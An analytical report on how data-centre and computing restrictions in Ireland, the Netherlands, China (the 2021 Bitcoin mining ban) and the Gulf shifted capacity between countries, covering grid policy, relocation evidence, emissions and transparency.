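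US chip restrictions are now the largest threat to Johor's planned data centres. In November 2026 the United States tightened its rules on exporting advanced chips to the region and on remote access to them from China. By the end of the month Nvidia had reportedly suspended server shipments to Malaysia and three neighbouring countries, according to The Star's *Is Malaysia's data centre boom already over?* (2026). A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of South-East Asia's contracted capacity may never be built. A property consultant in Johor was less pessimistic, saying that investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects dependent on Chinese customers would find it hardest to raise money.

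## Grid refusals in Dublin and planning limits in the Netherlands

Ireland and the Netherlands began restricting new data centres within about two years of Singapore. Around Dublin, the grid operator stopped offering them electricity connections, while Dutch authorities used planning rules to limit where the largest sites could go. A firm that lost a site in either country could look elsewhere in Europe, where much the same European law would usually apply.

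### How Dublin ran out of connections

Dublin had spare grid capacity when the data centre industry arrived. EirGrid, which runs Ireland's high-voltage network, traces this in *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) to power lines built in the 1970s and 1980s, especially two 400-kilovolt lines from Moneypoint, a power station on the west coast. The spare capacity allowed EirGrid to sign contracts with about 2 gigawatts of data centres, mostly around Dublin, without much new construction. Most of that capacity is now gone. EirGrid documents quoted in RTÉ's *Government warned of rising household bills as data centres strain grid* (2025) describe a new substation in west Dublin whose capacity was "exhausted by data centres before it was completed".

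In July 2020 EirGrid was still willing to connect data centres in congested areas if they agreed to cut their demand when asked. A year later the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), consulted on limits. It rejected a formal moratorium as contrary to government policy, according to the law firm Philip Lee. In November 2021 it directed the network companies to assess each application against a set of criteria instead. An official answer published by the Oireachtas (2024), the Irish parliament, lists them:

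- whether the site is in a constrained part of the grid
- whether the applicant can bring generation or storage at least equal to its demand
- whether it can reduce its draw on the grid on request by switching to that generation or storage
- whether it can reduce its consumption on request

According to the same answer, the direction was not a moratorium, but around Dublin it worked as one because EirGrid gave most weight to location. RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium* reports that just before Christmas 2021 EirGrid began telling developers it would connect no new data centres in the area until at least 2028. Developers had assumed that bringing their own generation would be enough. After a call with EirGrid, the head of IDA Ireland, the state agency for foreign investment, believed the company would still consider Dublin projects case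 by case, but EirGrid repeated its refusal in the new year. Philip Lee says the network companies issued almost no new connection offers after the direction.

When the CRU proposed its limits, EirGrid had agreed to connect about 1,800 megawatts of data centres and had applications for another 2,000, according to The Irish Times' *Future of 30 Irish data centres uncertain as regulators propose curbing development*. The 2,000 is a rough upper limit on the capacity that the refusals initially blocked, since developers often apply for more than they build.

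Local planning had much less effect. In 2022 South Dublin councillors voted to block further data centres, partly to keep power for housing, but the planning minister overturned the decision because it conflicted with national policy.

### Growth under the old contracts

The refusals did not stop data centres from using more electricity. The Central Statistics Office (CSO) publishes these figures for metered consumption:

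| Year | Data centre use (GWh) | Share of Irish electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7,663 | 23% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 22% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 21% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 18% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 14% |
| 2019 | 2,490 | 9% |
| 2015 | 1,240 | 5% |

Data centre consumption nearly doubled in the four years after the direction, because operators kept filling buildings that already had connections. Annual growth slowed from 31 percent in 2022 to 10 percent in 2025. But consumption in 2025 averaged about 875 megawatts, less than half of what EirGrid has contracted, so existing customers can keep increasing their use for years. The CRU cites an EirGrid forecast that contracted demand alone will bring data centres' share of electricity demand to 31 percent by 2034.

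So the refusals fell mainly on newcomers and on firms that had already used up their contracts. They may also have come after the building boom peaked. KPMG's *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026), a study for the Irish government, dates the peak in development activity and capacity growth to 2020, the year before the direction.

### The policy of December 2025

In December 2025 the CRU replaced the direction with a policy that requires a data centre to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the maximum it may draw from the grid. Within six years of switching on, the data centre must also meet at least 80 percent of its annual demand from additional Irish renewable projects not funded by state support schemes.

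These are large commitments for a 100-megawatt data centre. The network company counts only the part of a generator's capacity that it can rely on, so if it counts gas engines at 90 percent, the site needs 111 megawatts of them. At full load all year, the site would use 876 gigawatt-hours, and 80 percent of that is about 700 gigawatt-hours. Supplying that much from wind farms that average 30 percent of their maximum output would take about 270 megawatts of capacity.

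The full rules apply to sites of 10 megavolt-amperes or more, roughly 10 megawatts. Smaller sites can put the generator behind their own meter, and those under 1 megavolt-ampere do not have to provide any generation, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New data centre connection rules* (2026).

The generation requirement rules out Dublin because a data centre there would have to bring a generator that EirGrid can't connect. When a fault occurs on a power line, nearby generators all feed current into the fault, and circuit breakers have to interrupt that current safely. In Dublin the possible fault current is already close to or above what some equipment can handle, and every new power plant adds to it. EirGrid treats the whole Dublin region as constrained, and under the new process it ends an application for a constrained area on receipt. Reinforcing the network at 400 kilovolts would solve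 the problem, but EirGrid expects this to take considerable time.

EirGrid sees room for 50 to 100 megawatts of new data centres in each of the Galway, Limerick and Cork areas, or 150 to 300 in total, and possibly more where a wind or solar farm shares the connection point. It advises developers to assume that these areas can take new connections only from the mid-2030s, because years of other work are already scheduled at the substations.

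So far, developers have mostly expressed interest, which costs them very little, rather than signed contracts. EirGrid's market survey found interest in about 6 gigawatts of further data centres, at least twenty times what the three western areas could take. Hannah Daly, an energy researcher, used a survey figure of 5.8 gigawatts to model the policy's emissions, according to University College Cork's *Hannah Daly speaks at Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

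EirGrid opened the new process only in May 2026. Philip Lee estimates that an offer takes about seven and a half months if the generator already has its own connection offer. If the data centre and generator apply together, an offer can take up to 18 months under EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy V3* (2026). On these timetables, the first offers would arrive in 2027.

Some developers have turned to gas. RTÉ counted about 16 large data centres that rely on it for power. The CRU calculated that 17 planned ones would need as much gas as six large power stations, and warned that supply would be tight in extreme cold (The Irish Times, *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas*, 2026). The regulator has so far responded by proposing to allow the gas network to interrupt supply to large new users. *Energy and Infrastructure*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, says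 this would cover generators behind a data centre's own meter but not those that sell into the electricity market under the new policy. Developers who avoid the grid would therefore get a less secure gas supply than those who follow the policy.

Three environmental groups are challenging the policy in court. They argue that it breaches Irish and European law and would lock the country into gas, according to *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026), a statement by ClientEarth, one of the three. The High Court began hearing the case in November, according to The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026). The regulator's lawyers replied that its main role is to keep the electricity supply secure. Developers who invest now have to allow for the chance that the rules will change again.

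### The Dutch limits and Zeewolde

Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centres in July 2019 because the buildings were taking up scarce land and grid capacity. The pause lasted about a year. Amsterdam then let developers build again in designated areas, but limited growth to about 670 megavolt-amperes by 2030. Firms that wanted to be near Amsterdam's internet exchange, one of the largest in the world, had little reason to build elsewhere because of such a short delay.

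In February 2022, the Dutch government barred municipalities from approving data centres that cover more than 10 hectares and draw 70 megawatts or more, at first for nine months and permanently from 2024. It made exceptions for locations in two northern municipalities, Het Hogeland and Hollands Kroon, where Google and Microsoft already had large campuses. Smaller data centres can still go elsewhere if the municipality and the grid operator agree. The rule therefore steers the largest projects towards the north as well as restricting them.

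The best-known Dutch project to fail was a campus of about 200 megawatts that Meta, the owner of Facebook, planned on 166 hectares of farmland at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam. For much of the planning process the applicant was a company called Polder Networks, and residents did not officially know who was behind it. The town council approved the zoning plan in December 2021, early enough that the national restriction did not apply.

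Zeewolde had approved the campus, but the central government owned part of the land, and in March 2022 the Dutch Senate asked it to hold off selling. In the same month, a local party that opposed the campus won the town's elections. Meta paused the project and abandoned it in July. National politics, a land sale and a local vote had stopped the campus, and a developer would find these much harder to predict than a published size limit.

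### What happened to the projects

The best-known account of relocation from Dublin comes from a single story in The Times, which reported in August 2022 that Amazon and Microsoft had halted projects there. Both had planning permission, but Amazon had reportedly learned that it would not qualify for a grid connection (Swinhoe, 2022). An unnamed source told the newspaper that Amazon was building in London instead and that Microsoft was considering London, Frankfurt and Madrid, according to Engadget's *Microsoft and Amazon reportedly halt plans to build data centers in Ireland*. The Times had also seen text messages in which a Microsoft executive complained to IDA Ireland that EirGrid's policy still looked like a moratorium. The messages are good evidence that the refusals affected Microsoft, but the destinations are less certain. Neither company had commented, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft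 and Amazon have had to cancel several new data centers*.

Spain is the next most commonly suggested destination. The Journal (2024), an Irish news site, reported that some operators were choosing Aragon, a region in the north-east where Amazon and Microsoft both planned to invest, and that Ireland received none of the €35 billion that Amazon announced for European data centres that September. The Irish refusals did not start these two firms' Spanish plans, though they may have enlarged them. Amazon had announced its first Aragon data centres in 2019 and Microsoft its Madrid cloud region in early 2020, both before the Irish direction.

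Other projects stopped. Dataplex, an Irish developer, went into voluntary liquidation after EirGrid denied it power at two sites, according to Data Center Dynamics. ABC News' *Ireland embraced data centers that the AI boom needs* describes a finished Digital Realty building in Dublin that stood idle in December 2024 because it had no grid connection. South Dublin's council refused Google permission for a third building at Grange Castle in 2024, citing insufficient grid capacity, even though Google said it would use a connection it already had. Google appealed, which suggests it still preferred Dublin to the alternatives.

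The refusals also led developers to plan data centres elsewhere in Ireland, as Business Post's *Dublin ban sees 21 new data centres planned outside city* shows. Some became interested in County Offaly, an hour's drive west of Dublin. Few of the planned centres seem to have been built. KPMG found that the Dublin area still had 99 percent of the country's installed computing capacity in 2024.

The regional grids are also weaker than Dublin's. A paper obtained by The Irish Times (2026) warned that data centres sent to other regions would probably create a new constrained area wherever they tried to connect. The energy department replied that the CRU's newer rules effectively prevent this, though the rules may do so by refusing the data centres a connection there as well.

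Spain is the one plausible destination abroad for the computing Meta had planned at Zeewolde. Meta announced a large campus at Talavera de la Reina in central Spain in March 2022, the month it paused Zeewolde. A project of that size takes many months to prepare, so Meta must have been working on it while the Dutch plan was still active. It may have been comparing the two sites or planning to build both. The Nordic countries do not seem to have benefited from Zeewolde's failure, although Meta already had campuses at Luleå in Sweden and Odense in Denmark. Late in 2022, Meta cancelled an expansion at Odense while redesigning its data centres for AI.

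The evidence therefore supports only a very rough estimate of the relocation rate. Among the projects waiting for an Irish grid connection in 2021, which totalled about 2,000 megawatts, only one move abroad has been publicly reported, Amazon's to London, and its size is unknown. The true rate is almost certainly higher, because a company with data centres in a dozen countries can put its next one in Frankfurt without disclosing that it would otherwise have built in Dublin.

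The industry warnings often cited to fill this gap are forecasts from people seeking a change in the rules, not evidence of moves. In April 2024 representatives of Microsoft and an industry group told an Irish minister that a blanket ban in Dublin would mean "customers will go elsewhere". In October 2026 a lobbyist was still warning in The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026) that connection delays deter investors, and suggested that the "stroke of a pen" could solve the problem.

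Amazon dropped a Dublin plant in 2025 because it could not get power in time. The plant is frequently mentioned as a loss, but it was not a data centre. ESB Networks, which runs the local distribution grid, told The Irish Times (2025) that the plant would have recycled servers.

### Speed and openness in the new locations

For a firm refused in Dublin, almost any site with available power would be quicker than waiting until 2028, let alone the mid-2030s. Aragon's government offers faster permits and has declared some data centres to be of "general interest", which speeds up their environmental assessments and exempts them from certain taxes. London and Frankfurt are less clearly better, since both have congested grids. Regional sites in Ireland look slowest, because a developer there faces the same national queue for network upgrades and a weaker grid, so moving within the country may take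 longer than moving abroad.

None of the destinations is opaque in the way that critics of strict approval fear. Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Germany all apply the European Union's rules on environmental assessment, which require developers of large projects to publish information and let the public comment. Britain has left the Union but kept similar planning procedures. In practice, though, Aragon's fast track leaves objectors less time, and Amazon and Microsoft would not tell The Journal how much water their data centres there use or will use. In the Netherlands, too, the developer at Zeewolde was able to hide its name for a long time.

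The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive also requires owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report each year on electricity and water use, renewable energy, waste heat and other measures. The first reports were due in September 2024, but well under half of the data centres thought to be in scope took part. London is outside the scheme, so if Amazon did move a project there, it would not appear in the European database.

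The public would learn little about any one data centre even from a complete database. The European Commission publishes totals for each country and for the Union, and its rules keep reports from individual data centres confidential. The directive separately requires owners to publish much of the same information themselves, but they can withhold trade secrets. Governments can see more than residents can, but the reporting forms do not cover which customers use the computers or whether anyone is training an AI model on them.

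National statistics can be more up to date than Commission figures. In December 2024 The Journal quoted a Commission report that put data centres' share of Irish electricity use at 18 percent, which was the CSO's figure for 2022. But the CSO's source data do not classify data centres separately, so its statisticians identify them by searching for operators' names, reading industry reports and checking which customers use unusually large amounts of power.

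## China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining

In the spring of 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, when it had almost half of the industry's computing power. This is the best-measured case of a government closing off computing, because researchers have monthly estimates of where miners were working, while nobody knows how much capacity left Dublin or the Netherlands. But mining machines are small, work independently and are easy to ship, so AI computing would probably move more slowly than they did.

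The ban was also harsher than the restrictions in Singapore or Ireland, because it closed sites that were already running. Inner Mongolia acted first, in March, and other provinces, including Sichuan and Xinjiang, followed in May and June. The government's reasons were financial stability and energy conservation, according to *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, a Reuters report reposted by LexisNexis.

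### How researchers count and locate the machines

Bitcoin miners run machines that compete to guess a number. The winner adds the next block of transactions to the currency's public record and receives new bitcoin and transaction fees. The software adjusts the difficulty so that someone wins about every ten minutes, however many machines take part. Anyone can therefore use the difficulty and the pace of new blocks to calculate the hashrate, which is the network's total guesses per second. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (De Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022) estimates that in May 2021 about 2.9 million machines were making 160 billion billion guesses a second, or 160 exahashes per second (EH/s), and drawing about 13 gigawatts.

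Miners' locations are harder to establish. Most miners join pools, which combine their guesses and share the rewards, and only the pool can see the internet address from which a miner connects. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge, arranged for up to four pools to share totals by country. According to its *Methodology*, these pools covered 32 to 38 percent of the network. The centre assumes that these pools' miners are typical of all miners and that their internet addresses show their true locations.

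The second assumption is weaker, because a miner can use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country. The August 2021 data put more than 9 percent of the world's mining in Ireland and Germany, where the centre knew of little or no mining growth. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) attributes these shares to miners elsewhere who were rerouting their connections.

### The capacity that moved

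The Cambridge estimates of each country's share of the network are:

| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

Bitcoin's total hashrate fell by 38 percent in June 2021, which was roughly China's share just before the ban. Rauchs takes this match as a sign that Chinese miners stopped at about the same time. The hashrate reached its low on 27 June and had almost fully recovered by 21 December, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

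China's share of Bitcoin mining had already fallen by almost 30 percentage points before the government acted, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). The share could have fallen because mining was growing faster elsewhere, so the drop doesn't prove that machines were leaving. Still, the United States and Kazakhstan were already gaining, and some of their gains after June would have come without the ban.

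US Bitcoin mining capacity rose from 15.74 EH/s in January 2021 to 26.18 in June. At the same growth rate, it would have reached about 53 EH/s by January 2022, but it reached 71. By this rough estimate, the ban explains about 18 of the 45 EH/s that the United States added after June. The true effect may well be larger, since such fast growth is hard to sustain and some Chinese machines may already have arrived by June.

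By a similar calculation for the whole world, mining capacity that moved out of China could account for at most about half of the growth elsewhere. China had about 70 EH/s before the ban (44 percent of 160 EH/s) and about 40 EH/s in January 2022, a loss of about 30 EH/s. Capacity outside China grew by about 58 EH/s over the same period.

The two main destinations differed in how much outsiders could learn about mining there. In Kazakhstan, most of the new miners may have been unregistered. In the United States, some of the largest mining companies are publicly listed and must publish accounts, but there is no official registry of mines. Gill, Stinner and Tyrell (2026), in *Local electricity price effects of Bitcoin mining in renewable-rich energy systems*, had to compile their own list, and confirmed 112 operating sites with a combined capacity of 9,234.5 megawatts at the end of 2024. About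 half of that capacity was in Texas. A good part of the relocated computing therefore went to a country more open than China, but even there researchers took years to map it.

### The capacity that stayed and hid

China's reported share of Bitcoin mining jumped from zero in August 2021 to 22.29 percent, or 30.47 EH/s, in September. Nobody could have built that much capacity in a month. The Cambridge centre thinks it more likely that many miners had kept working, or soon restarted, through foreign proxy servers, and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. Using a distant server costs a miner money because a winning guess that arrives late may earn nothing.

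The centre's figures support this explanation. The network grew by only about 16 EH/s between August and September, from roughly 121 to 137. Unless miners elsewhere shut down on a large scale that month, about half of the Chinese capacity that appeared in the September data must already have been running in August, when it was counted under other countries.

By these estimates, China had more than half of its earlier mining capacity running seven months after the ban. Some of it may have been new equipment, and more capacity may have remained hidden behind foreign addresses. The underground miners spread their machines over many small sites and used electricity from outside the public grid. The government's enforcement had partly failed, and the move underground made the industry harder for everyone else to observe.

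The Cambridge map has not been updated since January 2022, and a later survey of mining firms, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), collected no data from China. The best current figures come from Hashrate Index, a data site run by the mining services company Luxor. Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* for the third quarter of 2026 (Philpot, 2026) gives China 12.2 percent of the network, or about 115 EH/s, behind the United States with 36.7 percent and Russia with 17.2 percent. China's hashrate is therefore higher than before the ban, but its power use has probably not risen as much, because newer machines make many more guesses per unit of electricity. Enforcement still has some effect. Philpot attributes an 8 percent fall in China's hashrate over the past year to continued pressure on underground miners in Xinjiang.

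### Carbon emissions after the move

De Vries and colleagues studied how the move affected emissions in a commentary for the energy journal *Joule*. They combined the Cambridge estimates of miners' locations with each place's 2019 electricity mix to calculate the average carbon dioxide released per kilowatt-hour. This average rose from 478 grams in 2020 to 558 in August 2021, an increase of 17 percent. The renewable share fell from 41.6 to 25.1 percent, while the share of natural gas doubled to 30.8 percent.

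The main reason they suggest is the loss of Chinese hydropower. Miners used to move their machines to Sichuan and Yunnan for the rainy season and return to coal-burning provinces such as Xinjiang when it ended. After the ban, many miners depended on American gas or on coal plants in Kazakhstan, which emit more than Chinese ones.

De Vries and colleagues checked the mining pools' location data against two sudden events. The data had placed 44 percent of mining in China, and after the ban the network's hashrate was down 45 percent by early July. The data had placed 18 percent in Kazakhstan, and the hashrate fell 15 percent when the country lost its internet connection in January 2022. The data were therefore roughly right about where machines had been before each event.

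They are less reliable for August 2021, the month the emissions estimate depends on, because the pools then reported no mining in China. If hidden miners were using Sichuan's hydropower that month, the true increase was smaller than 17 percent; if they were using coal, it may have been larger. The estimate also uses each region's average electricity mix, although a new mine often causes a fossil-fuel plant to run more. *The Environmental Burden of the United States' Bitcoin Mining Boom* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) traced the power plants that generated more to supply the 34 largest American mines and found that 85 percent of the electricity came from fossil fuels.

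Before the ban, Sang and colleagues forecast that emissions would fall by 0.2 percent if Chinese miners spread out in proportion to existing mining elsewhere, and rise by 4.4 percent if they went where mining was most profitable, according to *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024). The later estimate also points to a rise, which is consistent with the second case. Moving computing can therefore defeat the environmental purpose of closing a site, but only if the new site has dirtier power.

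### Kazakhstan's power shortage

Kazakhstan had cheap coal power and a border with China, and its share of mining more than doubled between April and August 2021. On 30 September the energy minister, Magzum Mirzagaliyev, reported that electricity consumption had risen 7 percent in a year, compared with the usual 2 percent, according to bne IntelliNews. The Government of Kazakhstan (2021) attributed the increase to mining and confirmed that the country was short of power.

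In mid-October three large coal-fired plants shut down, and the grid operator, KEGOC, began rationing electricity. Forkast, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the failures had removed more than 1,000 megawatts of generation. KEGOC put the new demand from miners at over 1,000 megawatts as well, so ageing power plants probably contributed about as much to the shortage as the miners did.

The government knew about only part of this demand. The 50 registered miners used around 600 megawatts, according to Data Center Dynamics (2021), which also reported blackouts in six regions. Officials estimated that illegal mines might be using up to twice as much (Fortune, 2021), or 1,200 megawatts.

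Kazakhstan regulated mining rather than banning it, and miners who had fled China's restrictions faced new ones there within four months. The energy ministry proposed limiting newly licensed mines to 1 megawatt each and 100 megawatts in total, according to CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan’s Crypto Miners Face New Regulations After Contributing to Power Shortages* (2021). The government also set up a registry, raised taxes and pursued unregistered miners. After further blackouts in January 2022, it cut off all electricity for mining until the end of the month, a miner told Forkast. By the third quarter of 2026, the country's hashrate had fallen to about 15 EH/s from a peak of 27 in October 2021, and it had dropped out of the world's top ten. Philpot attributes the decline to years of rationing, compulsory coin sales and action against illegal operators.

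### How far AI campuses resemble mines

Most of the differences make an AI campus harder to move or hide than a mine. The operating American mines that Gill and colleagues counted range from 0.5 to 700 megawatts and average 82.5. A miner can divide a large operation among dozens of warehouses without losing output, because each machine works independently and exchanges little data with its pool. The chips in an AI training run have to stay together on a fast network, so a developer can't scatter a campus of several hundred megawatts in the same way. Inference is easier to spread out, since a single request needs far fewer chips.

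Mining machines are also unusually easy to move. A common model, the Antminer S19, weighs 14.35 kilograms. If China had 44 percent of the world's 2.9 million machines and they all weighed about that much, its machines weighed about 18,000 tonnes in total, which one large cargo ship could carry. Their owners were also used to moving them. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 percent over a single rainy season. An AI company could ship its chips too, but it would need another building, cooling system and substation at the new site.

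Build time is therefore a bigger obstacle for AI than for Bitcoin mining. The mining network recovered in under six months because the machines already existed and some hosts had power available. In Milam County, Texas, miners took over a former aluminium smelter with a large substation. An AI campus usually needs new buildings, and even DayOne's fast project in Johor took about a year and a half to open its first two.

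Export licences are another barrier that miners hardly faced. Sang and colleagues could model the miners' choice of country with electricity prices, shipping times and shipping costs. For a firm that wants to put advanced American AI chips abroad, the US government's permission can matter more than all three. Licences are much more of an obstacle to moving computing out of the United States than to moving it in.

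Bitcoin's payment system drew mining capacity abroad, and AI has no close equivalent. The network pays out about the same amount of bitcoin however many machines take part, so when Chinese miners stopped, everyone else's share of the rewards rose, which attracted more machines until the total recovered. Ibañez and colleagues expect the same after any national ban that doesn't lower Bitcoin's price. A shortage of AI computing may raise the price that other data centres can charge, but customers can respond by using less, so some of the capacity that is refused approval may never be built anywhere.

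Bitcoin mining has many owners. The 49 firms in the Cambridge survey of 2024 ran only about half of the network, and the rest belonged to others, including individuals. A handful of companies own most of the largest AI campuses, so a government can find and question them more easily than it can miners. But these companies can also build their next project in another country without moving any existing machines, which makes new AI capacity more mobile than a small miner's equipment.

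AI companies can also afford to operate in more places than Bitcoin miners can. Electricity is by far the largest running cost of a mine, and Gill and colleagues found that, of the factors they tested, only the price of industrial electricity significantly predicted which American states miners entered. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, AI computing costs much more to set up than mining but can earn far more per unit of electricity. Its owners can therefore pay more for power if that lets them start earlier.

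Mining companies are converting Bitcoin mines to AI data centres because the sites already have land and a grid connection. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion of contracts for AI and similar computing, and that conversions are one reason American mining capacity is shrinking. The converted sites are harder for a grid to accommodate because, unlike mines, they can't yet switch off almost at once when power is scarce.

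## American AI campuses in the Gulf

In May 2025 the United States reached agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia to build some of the world's largest AI data centres in the Gulf and fill them with American chips. The Gulf governments wanted the data centres for reasons of their own, and Washington, which controls the chips, helped to arrange the deals. Critics of strict approval nonetheless often cite these projects as computing that slow permits and crowded grids drove out of America.

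### What the agreements promised

The plan for Abu Dhabi was a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 10 square miles, which would be the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company, would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

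The first gigawatt is a $30 billion project called Stargate UAE, in which G42's partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The Commerce Department described a G42-led consortium in which American partners would also invest. Khazna, a developer owned by G42, is putting up the buildings. OpenAI has since pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites, and the Abu Dhabi campus has reportedly dropped the Stargate name, according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*.

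The two governments reserved the computing for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the agreed supply at 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would keep a fifth and American companies would get the rest. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres.

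Saudi Arabia's deal was a looser collection of investments within a $600 billion economic package. Patel and colleagues list $20 billion that DataVolt, a Saudi developer, would put into American data centres, $14 billion that Oracle would spend in the kingdom over ten years, and a $5 billion "AI Zone" with Amazon. Humain, a new company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, planned to install up to 1,000 megawatts of AMD and Nvidia systems over five years, starting in 2026.

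### What has been built

By 8 December 2026 Khazna had finished two buildings in Abu Dhabi for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to test the equipment before customers use it, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The two buildings hold 4 percent of the planned capacity and took almost 19 months from the ground-breaking. A photo caption in Nagraj (2026), *UAE–US AI Campus*, calls the first phase complete, but in May 2025 "Phase 1" meant the whole first gigawatt.

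Khazna is also about to hand over a 100-megawatt site in the emirate of Ajman, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026). In Saudi Arabia, Humain and DataVolt have begun work on the first 100 megawatts of a campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, as MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported in September.

| Project | Announced (MW) | Finished (MW) | State of the work in late 2026 | Source |
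|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5,000 | 200 | commissioning | Telecompaper |
| Khazna site, Ajman | 100 | 100 | handover due | MEED |
| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon | 1,500 | 0 | first 100 MW under construction | MEED |
| Amazon, Saudi AI Zone | up to 50 | 0 | due by 2028 | Fattah and colleagues |

These projects total 6,650 megawatts announced and 300 megawatts finished, though the finished capacity was not yet in full service. DayOne's campus in Johor, at 473 megawatts, is larger than that finished capacity. Humain says it will build more than 6,000 megawatts in total, which probably includes Oxagon. Latitude Media, an energy news site, counted 233 data centres operating in the Gulf in the spring of 2026, but most of them are unrelated to the 2025 agreements.

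### The attractions of the Gulf

Industrial electricity in the UAE and Saudi Arabia costs 5 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, about half the American rate, according to Latitude Media. A gigawatt campus running at full load uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so its owner would save roughly $480 million a year by building in the Gulf rather than the United States. That is 1.6 percent of the $30 billion cost of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. Most AI companies would give up a saving of that size to start a year earlier.

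The Gulf's advantage in speed seems to have been small even before the war with Iran. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026) modelled the economics of data centres and found that connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months on average in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States. If a gigawatt campus has to earn back $80 million a month, a two-month lead is worth $160 million, which equals about four months of savings on electricity.

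An average for 100-megawatt sites may understate the lead for much larger ones, since a developer in Northern Virginia can wait five years or more for a grid connection. But large campuses would strain the Emirati grid too. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. The first gigawatt would equal about 5 percent of that demand and be far easier to supply.

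Permits are also easier to get. *If Compute is the New Oil*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Gulf states as more accommodating regulators than the United States. In Transformer, Tim Fist, who co-wrote a report on power for AI, cited the Gulf's lighter permitting and its experience in building power plants quickly as advantages. The effect of permitting alone is hard to judge, because the developer in Abu Dhabi answers to the president's brother, and a project with that backing would probably get its permits quickly under almost any rules.

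Gulf investors have plenty of money and accept lower returns. Patel and colleagues argue that these investors will make speculative investments that finance chiefs at American companies won't. But they can also invest abroad. In 2025 G42's cloud unit, Core42, was already running a 10-megawatt data centre in Texas and a 70-megawatt campus in New York State, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has put money into a data centre near Paris. Gulf investors put money into sites in the Gulf mainly because governments there want a domestic industry that doesn't depend on oil.

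Nearby customers are a better reason to build in the region. The Commerce Department said nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. A signal in fibre can travel that distance and back in under 40 milliseconds, which is fast enough for any chatbot. Companies that want to give users in India, East Africa and the Gulf fast responses would have needed capacity somewhere in the region even if it had been easy to build in Virginia. Part of the campus is for local use. Larry Ellison of Oracle said the first gigawatt could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models.

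The US government had diplomatic reasons to encourage the projects. CSIS describes China as a viable alternative supplier for both countries, with less advanced chips but few export restrictions. American officials hoped that a large supply of Nvidia chips would keep Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival, out of the region. The government was promoting these sites abroad while trying to speed up permits at home by executive order.

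### Whether American approvals pushed the projects out

CSIS argues that the growing electricity demand of American data centres is running into permitting limits and grid bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to build abroad. Data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, and forecasters expected that share to triple by 2028. Patel and colleagues likewise wrote that American grids were reaching their physical limits just as the Gulf became available as a place to build.

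Transformer gave an earlier version of the argument in late 2024. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, blamed a "power crunch", and the article cited a forecast that AI data centres worldwide would need another 130 gigawatts by 2030, while American power generation would grow by only 30. Comparing global demand with American supply exaggerates the American shortage. The Middle East Institute, another Washington think tank, cites projections that the United States will add 400 to 600 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2040, or about 27 to 40 a year. Some of that will be solar, which usually produces well below its rated capacity, but the projected growth is still much faster than the 2024 forecast implied.

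Brookings accepts that grid connections can take years in parts of the United States and that permits and local opposition add delays. But it also finds that the country has "one of the fastest time-to-power rates in the world", and that American developers are installing on-site generation faster than their peers in most other large economies. Both can be true because the country has many grids and thousands of local governments, so a developer who faces a long queue in Virginia can look for a site in Texas before looking in Abu Dhabi.

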